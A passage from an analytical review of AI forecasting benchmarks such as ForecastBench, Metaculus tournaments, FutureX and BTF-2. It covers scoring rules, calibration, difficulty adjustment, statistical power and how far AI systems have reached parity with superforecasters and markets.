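| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Foresees every rare event perfectly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
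| Has some skill on the even-odds questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The last forecaster wins clearly, even if the rare events are wars and financial crises that a government would pay a great deal to foresee. A forecaster could match the score from perfect foresight on rare events with even less skill, by sorting the even-odds questions into some with a 72% chance and others with a 28% chance.

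The logarithmic score gives more weight to rare events than the Brier score does. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the Brier score penalises a small error equally at any probability, while the logarithmic score penalises it more near 0% or 100%. Suppose one forecaster says 54.5% when the true chance is 50%, and another says 5% when it is 0.5%. Both are off by 4.5 percentage points and lose an average of 0.002 on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, the second loses more than eight times as much as the first.

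Another approach is to compare each score with a baseline, as in the skill score 1 − *B*/*B*₀, where *B* is the forecaster's Brier score and *B*₀ is the baseline's. In a town where it rains on half of all days, predicting the base rate every day gives a Brier score of 0.25. In a town where it rains on a tenth of days, it gives 0.09. A weather forecaster who scored 0.20 in the first town and 0.072 in the second would have a skill score of 0.2 in both. But dividing by the smaller baseline magnifies every error in the drier town. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happen at different rates.

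### Calibration and the next pope

Calibration can favour the less useful forecaster, even though it seems to avoid the problem above by comparing each stated probability with what happened. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals are choosing a pope from among themselves, and a benchmark has one question per cardinal on whether he will be elected. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly one in a hundred is elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts give no information about who it will be. A second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each, and one of the front-runners wins. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because 20% of the "10%" group won and none of the "0.5%" group did.

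The Brier score is better for the second forecaster, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. MacKay gives a standard formula that shows why. It groups forecasts by their stated probability and splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) − resolution + calibration error

Here *f* is the fraction of events that happened overall. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often events happened in each group and *f*, so it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened.

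| | 1% for everybody | Five front-runners |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(1 − *f*) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Calibration error (added) | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The calibration error also depends on luck. In a group of five front-runners with at most one winner, the observed rate can only be 0% or 20%, so no single election could have shown that 10% was right. If an outsider had won, the second forecaster would have scored 0.0104, slightly worse than the first.

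The same thing happens with real systems. In the BTF-2 backtest, Liptay and colleagues found that an agent based on Grok 4.20 had the lowest calibration error of the four agents (0.003) but the worst Brier score (0.165). The Opus 4.6 agent had a slightly higher calibration error (0.005) but nearly twice the resolution, and its Brier score was 0.131.

Calibration still matters to anyone who has to weigh a probability against the consequences of acting on it. In FABench, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within one point of each other on the Brier Index when they could search. But the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 11.0 percentage points for Claude and 5.8 for GPT-6 Astra, so a user who acts on the stated probabilities would be better off with GPT-6 Astra.

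### What the Brier Index changes

The Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), is now the main measure on ForecastBench. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can picture the squared units of a Brier score. The square root undoes the squaring, and subtracting it from 1 makes higher scores better. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes an index of about 70.6. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would get the same index.

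The index differs from the percentage of questions the forecaster got right. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51.

The index leaves rankings unchanged, because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index. It therefore has the same problem with mixed questions, and the two skilled forecasters in the 100-question example would keep their order, with indexes of 64.6 and 68.6. But the index changes the size of the gaps between scores. Lowering a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point to the index, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. When Kučinskas and colleagues used the index to redraw ForecastBench's trend line from the same forecasts, the projected date for AI to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027.

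They first described the index as a proper score, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question the index is 100 × (1 − |*f* − *o*|), where *f* is the forecast and *o* the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects 58 points for forecasting 70% and 70 points for forecasting 100%. Averaging the squared errors over many independent questions before taking the square root nearly removes this incentive to exaggerate. In their example with ten questions, the forecast with the best expected score was close to the honest one.

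### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

New models join live benchmarks after old questions have resolved, so two forecasters may have no questions in common. In October 2025 ForecastBench began adjusting scores for difficulty. For questions from databases, it uses what statisticians call a two-way fixed effects model:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the Brier score of forecaster *i* on question *j*, *a*ᵢ is the forecaster's general level, *d*ⱼ is the question's difficulty and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remainder. The benchmark estimates all the levels and difficulties together, then subtracts each question's difficulty from the scores on that question.

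Suppose Ann scored 0.10 on questions from 2024 and Ben scored 0.08 on questions from 2026, where lower scores are better. A model that answered both sets scored 0.13 on the first and 0.09 on the second, which suggests that the later questions were easier by 0.04. Ann beat the model by 0.03 and Ben beat it by only 0.01, so the adjusted ranking puts Ann first, even though Ben has the better raw score.

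This works only if the model was equally good on both sets. An old model's training data becomes increasingly out of date, so by 2026 it might do badly on questions that were not especially hard, and Ben would get too much credit. Dominus notes that ForecastBench leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The method also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every kind of question. For example, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and share no questions with GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between them is extrapolated entirely through other models, and Good Judgment raises this as an objection.

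For market questions on its main leaderboard, ForecastBench takes the market's own squared error as the difficulty. The adjusted score is then the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. To turn this into an index, the benchmark adds back *C*, the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions:

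index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + adjusted score))

*C* changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August 2026 it rose by 37%, and the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score was the same. Forecasters' indexes can therefore be compared on the same day, but an index published in April can't be compared with one from August.

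The market adjustment also assumes that beating the market is equally hard on all questions. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by the market price and found that forecasters did better relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, so a lucky mix of questions could substantially improve a forecaster's score. Correcting for the mix, however, changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

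ForecastBench averages the market and database results with equal weight. The superforecasters have 521 resolved database questions and 57 resolved market questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each database question in their overall score.

### Metaculus's peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus compares forecasters with others who answered the same question, so it needs no separate estimate of difficulty. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, the peer score is

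100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *p* for the other forecasters)

If three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens, their peer scores are 49.0, 5.9 and −54.9, which add up to zero. If the event was easy to foresee, everybody gets a good logarithmic score and the differences are small. The peer score is proper because forecasters can't change the part that depends on the others' forecasts.

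Comparing forecasters by their peer scores assumes that the competition is equally strong on every question. A forecaster who answers only questions that attract beginners will get higher peer scores than an equally good forecaster who competes with experts.

A head-to-head score is a peer score with only two forecasters, 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the forecaster and the opponent gave to the outcome. Metaculus uses it to compare a team of AI systems with a team of professionals. If the AI team says 70% and the professionals say 80%, the AI team scores −13.4 if the event happens and +40.5 if it doesn't. In spring 2026, the AI team lost an average of 2.5 points per yes/no question, the same as if it had always given the true outcome 78% when the professionals gave it 80%.

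Dominus cites Forecasting Research Institute simulations that tested how well several methods recovered the true order of forecasters who had answered different questions. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.91 for the difficulty adjustment, 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain average Brier scores (1 would be a perfect match). This is good evidence against ranking by plain averages, but weaker evidence that the difficulty adjustment is better than peer scores, because the result depends on how the simulated forecasters behave.

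### FutureX's rating from weekly rounds

FutureX has new questions every week, and raw scores can change for reasons unrelated to skill. In the first week of May 2026, every system listed scored zero on the two open-ended levels, so none of them could score above 30 overall. Chai and colleagues' entry, FutureGPTv1, won that week with 26.4, about half the 51.7 it had scored two weeks earlier.

The overall leaderboard therefore uses a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into ratings. In its usual form, the probability that system *i* beats system *j* is

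1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are their ratings. FutureX fits the ratings to the latest eight weeks and lists only systems that took part in at least three of them. Two systems that never met can still be compared if they faced some of the same opponents. The model assumes that each system's strength can be expressed as one number and stays constant over the eight weeks. A model of this kind also ignores the size of a win.

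On 17 June 2026, FutureGPTv1 had a rating of 4.61 and H2O's Super Agent had 2.40, although H2O had the higher average score (50.0 against 44.7). Under the rating formula, FutureGPTv1 should beat H2O about 90% of the time. But each finished ahead of the other in two of the four rounds from mid-April to mid-May. FutureGPTv1's higher rating must come from other weeks or from results against other systems, and eight weeks is a short record to support a figure as high as 90%.

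### How many questions are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. When two forecasters answer the same *n* questions, the 95% margin of error for the gap between their average Brier scores is 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of their score gaps on individual questions.

Liptay and colleagues compared Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 1,417 questions in BTF-2, using the same research summaries and instructions. The newer model was better by 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.016. That interval implies an *s* of about 0.134, from which one can work out what other numbers of questions would show:

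| Questions | Margin of error | True gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| 300 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| 1,417 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 8,800 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The last column is larger because a true gap equal to the margin of error would be missed about half the time, whenever chance made the measured gap smaller than that margin.

So a benchmark with 300 questions can't reliably separate forecasters whose scores differ by 0.01. A gap that size is large enough to matter. Liptay and colleagues calculate that it equals being 10 percentage points closer to the truth on every question, or 50 points closer on one question in 25. FABench has 287 questions, and its five best models, when given both the archive and screened web search, score within about 0.010 of each other, so their order could easily be due to luck. Wang and colleagues also found that, for every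 model, the difference between using both sources and using either one alone was too small to distinguish from zero.

Liptay and colleagues say that BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004. The smallest significant gap in their main results is 0.007, between their best system and the average of four agents, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.011. The margin of error for that gap is about 0.0045, so a measured gap only slightly above 0.004 could be significant for forecasters this similar. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.004, the benchmark would need about 3,500 questions for that pair and 8,800 for the two Gemini models. BTF-2 can therefore detect a difference that small only between very similar forecasters, and even then not reliably.

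Even this precision requires all systems to answer the same questions, so that most of the luck in the outcomes affects them equally. If two perfectly calibrated forecasters who always say 80% or 20% answered separate sets of 300 questions, the margin of error for the gap between their scores would be 0.038, compared with 0.015 in the table.

Large leaderboards need stricter tests because, with many entries, a few will look good by chance. Dominus tested 527 forecasters against the market and judged that 90 of them might have no true advantage or disadvantage. About two of those 90 would appear significantly better than the market by luck alone.

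### Questions that depend on one event

The margins above assume that questions are independent. In September 2024, a forecaster might have faced dozens of questions about American policy, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election in November, so a forecaster who was wrong about the election would have been wrong on many questions at once.

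A standard formula gives the effective sample size as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between the score gaps on any two questions. If *ρ* is only 0.05, 300 questions provide as much information as 19 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 0.015 to about 0.06. Increasing the number of questions to 3,000 would raise the effective sample size only to just under 20.

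BTF-2's questions all come from the last three months of 2025, and many concern Gaza diplomacy. Liptay and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the results. Unless the method draws related questions together, it treats them as independent and makes the intervals too narrow. ForecastBench has a similar problem when its questions cover the same share price at several dates, because a price that jumps in the first week will often still be higher after a month.

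### Why bold forecasters top the table

Correlated questions also make it easier to reach the top of a leaderboard by gambling. In the extreme case, every answer is "yes" if a certain candidate wins an election and "no" otherwise. If the candidate has a 50% chance of winning, a forecaster who answers "yes" to every question with full confidence has a 50% chance of a perfect score.

| Forecast on every question | Score if the candidate wins | Score if the candidate loses | Expected score |
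|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but comes second whatever happens. Anyone who then picks the top-ranked system for next year's forecasts will get one with a worse expected score, 0.41.

The connection between the questions can be much weaker. Paleka and colleagues describe a case where one hidden coin flip sets the probability of "yes" for every question to either two thirds or one third. Honest forecasters answer 50% each time, while others bet on the flip and answer all the questions with 67% or all with 33%. With 100 questions, a forecaster who bet correctly beats an honest one about 96% of the time.

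This can happen even if no system gambles deliberately, because if a leaderboard has many models with different biases, some will happen to be overconfident in the right direction. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind, since their forecasts on related questions often contradict each other.

Forecasters do adjust their probabilities to improve their chances of winning. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who set out to "maximize my probability of winning" and preferred forecasts that few competitors shared. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that prizes for the top few places in Metaculus tournaments encouraged entrants to distort their probabilities and keep information to themselves. The incentive can also make people too cautious. MacKay once led a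 football forecasting contest with a few matches left and switched to safer probabilities to protect the lead. These were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting all along.

MacKay's remedies are to collect all forecasts before the first event and to make any reward proportional to the score. A prize for first place, or a bonus for passing a threshold, gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe, even when the scoring rule is proper. Metaculus divides its prize pool by accuracy, which helps, but entrants still lose no money for a very bad score.

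A leaderboard has no equivalent of proportional prizes, because most people look only at who is first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and reporting both their average score and how much their scores vary, much as investors consider a fund's risk. The forecast dates have to change too, because a set of questions about 2025 and another about 2026, both forecast from September 2024, would still depend on the same election.

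If each period depends on a separate coin flip, the forecaster who always says 90% must be right in at least eight of ten periods to beat the honest one, which has a 5.5% chance of happening. On a leaderboard with a hundred such forecasters making independent bets, five or six would still finish ahead of the honest forecaster. Separate periods therefore work best alongside the stricter tests that large leaderboards need.

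Separate forecasting periods are slow to collect, and a new model may have only one since its training cutoff. ForecastBench had run 33 rounds by August 2026, but rounds two weeks apart share many of the same pending elections, wars and interest-rate decisions, so they amount to far fewer than 33 separate periods.

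## Comparing models with people and markets

ForecastBench compares AI systems with members of the public, superforecasters and market prices, and Metaculus compares them with a team of professional forecasters. By summer 2026 the best systems had roughly caught up with the experts in both comparisons. The significance of this result depends on how long the people had to forecast, when they made their forecasts, and who could see a crowd forecast before making their own.

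### Who the models are up against

| Baseline | Forecasters | Time available | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's public survey | 500 people, about 49 per question | One hour for 20 questions | Median |
| ForecastBench's superforecaster panel | 39 people, about 8 per question | Nine days for 20 questions or more | Median |
| Metaculus's professional team | 10 people | Three days per question | Median, on yes/no questions |
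| Platform crowd | Anyone who takes part | As long as the question is open | Usually a median that favours recent forecasts |
| Prediction market | Anyone who trades | As long as the market is open | Current price |

Karger and colleagues found their public sample through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had an hour for 20 questions, or three minutes per question, including time to write down a reason, so this baseline shows what people can do with little effort. The superforecasters worked alone for about half of their nine days, then could read and discuss one another's forecasts and take on extra questions.

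Platform crowds and markets keep updating their forecasts, so their accuracy depends on when the benchmark records them. Autocast used the crowd's last forecast before each question closed, when many outcomes were nearly settled. ForecastBench uses the price on the day forecasts are due. Dominus found that even ten days made a difference on 3,175 resolved questions, where market prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 on the due date and 0.0843 ten days earlier.

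Crowd forecasts are generally well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, in which crowd forecasts mostly matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Thinly traded markets, like many of those in FABench's comparison with Polymarket, are easier to beat.

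Combining forecasts also makes a baseline harder to match. A reader of the October 2025 report by Bastani and colleagues objected that it compared single models with the median of a panel, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A model could therefore forecast better than a typical superforecaster and still be less accurate than the panel's median.

### ForecastBench from 2024 to October 2025

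In the first comparison, from July 2024, the two human groups and 17 language models answered the same 200 questions. None of the models had been trained or equipped specially for forecasting. Karger and colleagues tried them with several prompts, some including news articles or the crowd forecast. The table gives Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Data-series questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
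| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given crowd forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given crowd forecasts | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters beat the best model by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). Claude tied with the public overall, but it did better on data series and worse on market questions. Seeing the crowd forecast improved Claude's score on market questions considerably, while news articles didn't help the models. Even two years later, only 57 of the market questions had resolved, so the early market scores partly measured how close forecasts were to the crowd's forecast rather than to the outcome.

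By October 2025 the best model was GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their score had changed because more questions had resolved and the benchmark now adjusted for difficulty. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster with no skill scores 0.25. The superforecasters' score was 68% below that no-skill level, and GPT-4.5's was 60% below it. The public median had fallen from second place to 22nd as more models overtook it.

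Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The same method gave earlier dates for each half of the benchmark, June 2026 for data series and March 2026 for market questions. This is probably because OpenAI's o3 led on data series and GPT-4.5 led on markets, while overall parity requires one model to be good at both.

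### Likely parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Unlike the 2024 results, this finding is based on the tournament leaderboard, where developers may add search, extra training and any other aids. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it. Several language models then make forecasts, and another uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

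For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system were equally accurate, chance would put it at least this far behind 41% of the time. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, because a test with too few questions can also miss a real gap. The superforecasters were still in the top row of the institute's table, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces.

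AI systems matched the superforecasters on data-series questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only these questions and lists a system after about ten days. Early leads on this leaderboard can disappear. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one still did by mid-April.

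On market questions, Cassi's system became the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters. Based on calculations from the published index, the best AI entry in April had a Brier score about 0.002 worse than the market price on the same questions, whereas Cassi's was 0.022 better by August. The superforecasters' score was 0.0173 better than the market's throughout. Cassi's lead over them is therefore about 0.005, but the 95% interval for each score is more than 0.03 wide, so the order of the two could easily be wrong.

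### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the announcement. The company complained that the institute had compared constantly improving machines with people who had forecast only once, in July 2024.

Old forecasts can still show how accurate those people were, but a panel today might do better because its members could use AI. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. The institute had already acknowledged in its announcement that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

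Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them share forecasts and talk during the second half of the exercise. But the panel was small, whereas Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question and has some of them challenge the group's reasoning. The lack of updating applies to the AI entries too, because every entrant gives one forecast by the due date. This format doesn't test updating, which matters in practice, but it doesn't directly favour either side.

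The complaint about data-heavy questions is more serious, since data series supply half of the overall score. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on these questions because they can look up large amounts of data and work out base rates, so it stressed the market results. Good Judgment repeats that some market questions are much like the data-series ones, citing one on whether Lionel Messi will score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A sports database will resolve that question, but forecasters can't look up the results before the matches are played. A stronger objection than the Messi example is that developers have known the data-series templates for two years and can practise on them, which the superforecasters could not do.

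Testing many systems also raises the chance that one will beat the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing the superforecasters by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The true figure would be lower, since systems answering the same questions tend to be lucky together. The institute's p-values don't adjust for the number of systems tested, though it does advise that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

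The quotation comes from a survey that the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the panel's ForecastBench score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment complained that the institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group in its summary but left out their doubts about what such a win would mean.

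### Matching the crowd by copying it

For market questions, the prompts for ForecastBench's tournament models included a recent market price. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Half were within half a percentage point of the price, and 26 of 122 matched it exactly. A model can score well by copying the traders' estimate, even if it has no other information about the events.

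Dominus compared 30 pairs of runs by ForecastBench's own models, each pair answering identical questions with and without the market price. The median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes to the price made the forecasts slightly worse.

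The superforecasters also had the market price, and some used it. One wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". The scores of both the superforecasters and the models therefore include some of the traders' knowledge. But if a model adds no judgement of its own, its score measures something different from the score of a panel that does.

It is hard to tell from forecasts alone which systems are copying market prices. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of the forecasts on market questions were within half a percentage point of the market price. But half of the market questions have prices close to 0% or 100%, where an independent forecaster would often give nearly the same answer. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't address copying, and it is still unclear how much the leading systems rely on market prices.

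Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, and it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one decision. According to the company, superforecasters beat both. In September 2025 they were certain of a rate cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s percent. The Fed normally decides eight times a year, so there were few cases, and being certain instead of 92% sure improves a Brier score by only 0.0064.

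### Measuring the edge over the market

Dominus suggests marking a "copier line" on the leaderboard to show the score a model would get by submitting the price shown in the prompt. In August 2026 the line would have been at 70.9, with 204 of the 273 entries on or below it. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Without the line, a score of 68 looks far better than the no-skill score of 50, even though the model has added nothing to what it was given.

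He also recommends reporting the adjusted market score, which measures a forecaster's edge over the market price. If the price is 60% and the event happens, a forecaster who copied the price scores 0.16, the same as the market, and has an edge of zero. A forecaster who said 75% scores 0.0625 and has an edge of 0.0975.

A forecaster can also be useful without beating the market. Averaging its forecasts with the market prices gives this Brier score:

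½ × forecaster's score + ½ × market's score − ¼ × *D*

Here *D* is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the market prices. Averaging each forecast with the price beats the market alone whenever the forecaster's score is less than *D*/2 worse than the market's. If the forecasts typically differ from the price by 12 percentage points, *D* is about 0.0144, so averaging still helps when the forecaster's score is up to 0.007 worse than the market's. If the forecaster copies the market price, *D* is zero and averaging changes nothing.

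On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) did slightly worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone. The system must therefore have used information or reasoning that the price didn't already reflect.

In a wider analysis, Dominus tested whether any ForecastBench entry reliably beats the market. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The closest were Cassi, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017. An entry would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass the correction on its own.

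Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve a more lenient test because other people had named them beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues chose as the human standard before any of the questions resolved. It is much less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out that system when it was already at the top, and many of the same results went into the later test.

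Dominus writes that the 442 did worse than the price "they were handed", but the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompts. A model that copied the price in its prompt would fall about 0.008 short of the market and could count as worse. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for tournament systems because they can search for it. That standard is too strict for bare models limited to the prompt, so 442 probably overstates how many did worse than the price they were given. The analysis still gives good reason to doubt that any AI entry reliably beats the market.

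Limited evidence suggests that superforecasters can beat prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in undecided Alaska. The forecasters gave Democrats a higher chance than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three. The forecasters' advantage in those races equals about three quarters of the overall gap. The 16 results are also weak evidence because the same national swing affects many states.

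### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus' *FutureEval* combines a leaderboard of bare models, tournaments for purpose-built systems ("bots"), and human baselines. In most seasons since mid-2024, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") has answered some of the tournament questions. Bots and Pros therefore forecast on the same new questions at almost the same time, a comparison ForecastBench has included only once.

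Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their results on questions outside the comparison with the Pros, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the compared questions. It uses the same method to combine each team's forecasts. The Pros have three days per question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and can't see the Pros' forecasts or discussion.

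A head-to-head score below zero means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

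A score of −20 is equivalent to the bots always giving the true outcome a 65% probability when the Pros gave it 80%. At −0.26, the difference is a fraction of a percentage point. The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, which surprised Metaculus, but the intervals were too wide to rule one out. The gain between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck.

For summer 2026, Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the gap between the teams, and the interval in the table is calculated from that figure. The summer interval is wider than the spring one, so the smaller gap is not stronger evidence of a tie, and the change since spring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). In spring, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

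Individual Pros kept a clearer lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings are noisier than the team result, and they compare people who have read their colleagues' forecasts with bots working alone. Bots may gain more than Pros from being combined because they haven't already shared ideas. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

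However, adding more bots to a team doesn't keep improving its forecasts. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, because the weaker bots pulled the combined forecasts away from those of the best bots. Only a selected team of bots has therefore caught up with professionals.

### Bare models and purpose-built systems

Metaculus also enters its own bots, each of which gives a different language model the same short prompt and some search results, then combines five forecasts. These bots add little to the underlying models, though ForecastBench's baseline models get no news at all. One of the Metaculus bots, using OpenAI's o1, won the tournament in early 2025, and another, using o3, came second the following season. But by spring 2026 the best of them, using GPT-5.1, ranked 18th of 173.

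The software around the model had become more important. In autumn 2025, the top five purpose-built bots beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question. Models without this software were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good software was equivalent to around nine months of progress. In November 2026, Alexander estimated the gap at about six months and expected general models to match the best people by the end of the year. Metaculus had projected in May that its plain bots would pass the Pros around June 2027.

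The difference also shows in the Metaculus Cup. Metaculus's simple bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, but many entrants answer only a few questions. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Astral Codex Ten reported that people took the top two places in the same contest and a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third.

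AI systems then took the top two places in the summer Cup, which ended in September 2026. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Cup had only about fifty questions, so the order at the top depends heavily on luck. On 20 August a bot called laertes led the best human by 40 points, 661 to 621. A single question could produce that gap if the bot forecast 90% throughout, the person forecast 60%, and the event happened.

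de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI has equalled the best people. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with top forecasters, and now thinks they are close. He had expected human judgement to count for more, but he came to see much of it as a substitute for research that people don't have time to do. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question.

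### Earlier claims of superhuman forecasting

Several researchers claimed human-level results before these live comparisons supported them. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues found that 12 language models combined could rival a human crowd in a tournament, but Karger and colleagues note that the tournament had too few questions to settle whether they could.

Phan and colleagues went further that year, saying their system, 539, had beaten the Metaculus crowd. In a backtest on 177 questions, its Brier score was 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952, a tiny gap for so few questions. The lead also depended on Platt scaling, a correction that can move underconfident forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Without it, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, whose forecasts received no such correction. Danny Halawi tested the system on different questions and couldn't reproduce the result. Metaculus also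 says the system's search tool may have returned articles from after the forecast dates.

Alur and colleagues made a more careful claim of parity in November 2025. Their AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. They checked for leakage and found it in 1.65% of search results. Their live test included no superforecasters and covered 64 markets, too few to show whether the system or the market price was more accurate. Metaculus considered this the best of the parity claims but still didn't accept it in May 2026, because people still led the live leaderboards. Two months later, other systems had matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's live questions.

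## What a score says about forecasting ability

A good forecast requires finding the relevant evidence and judging what it implies. Weakness at either can produce the same Brier score, so the score alone doesn't show how well a system does each. It also measures performance only on the benchmark's questions, while most users want forecasts on other questions.

### Research and judgment

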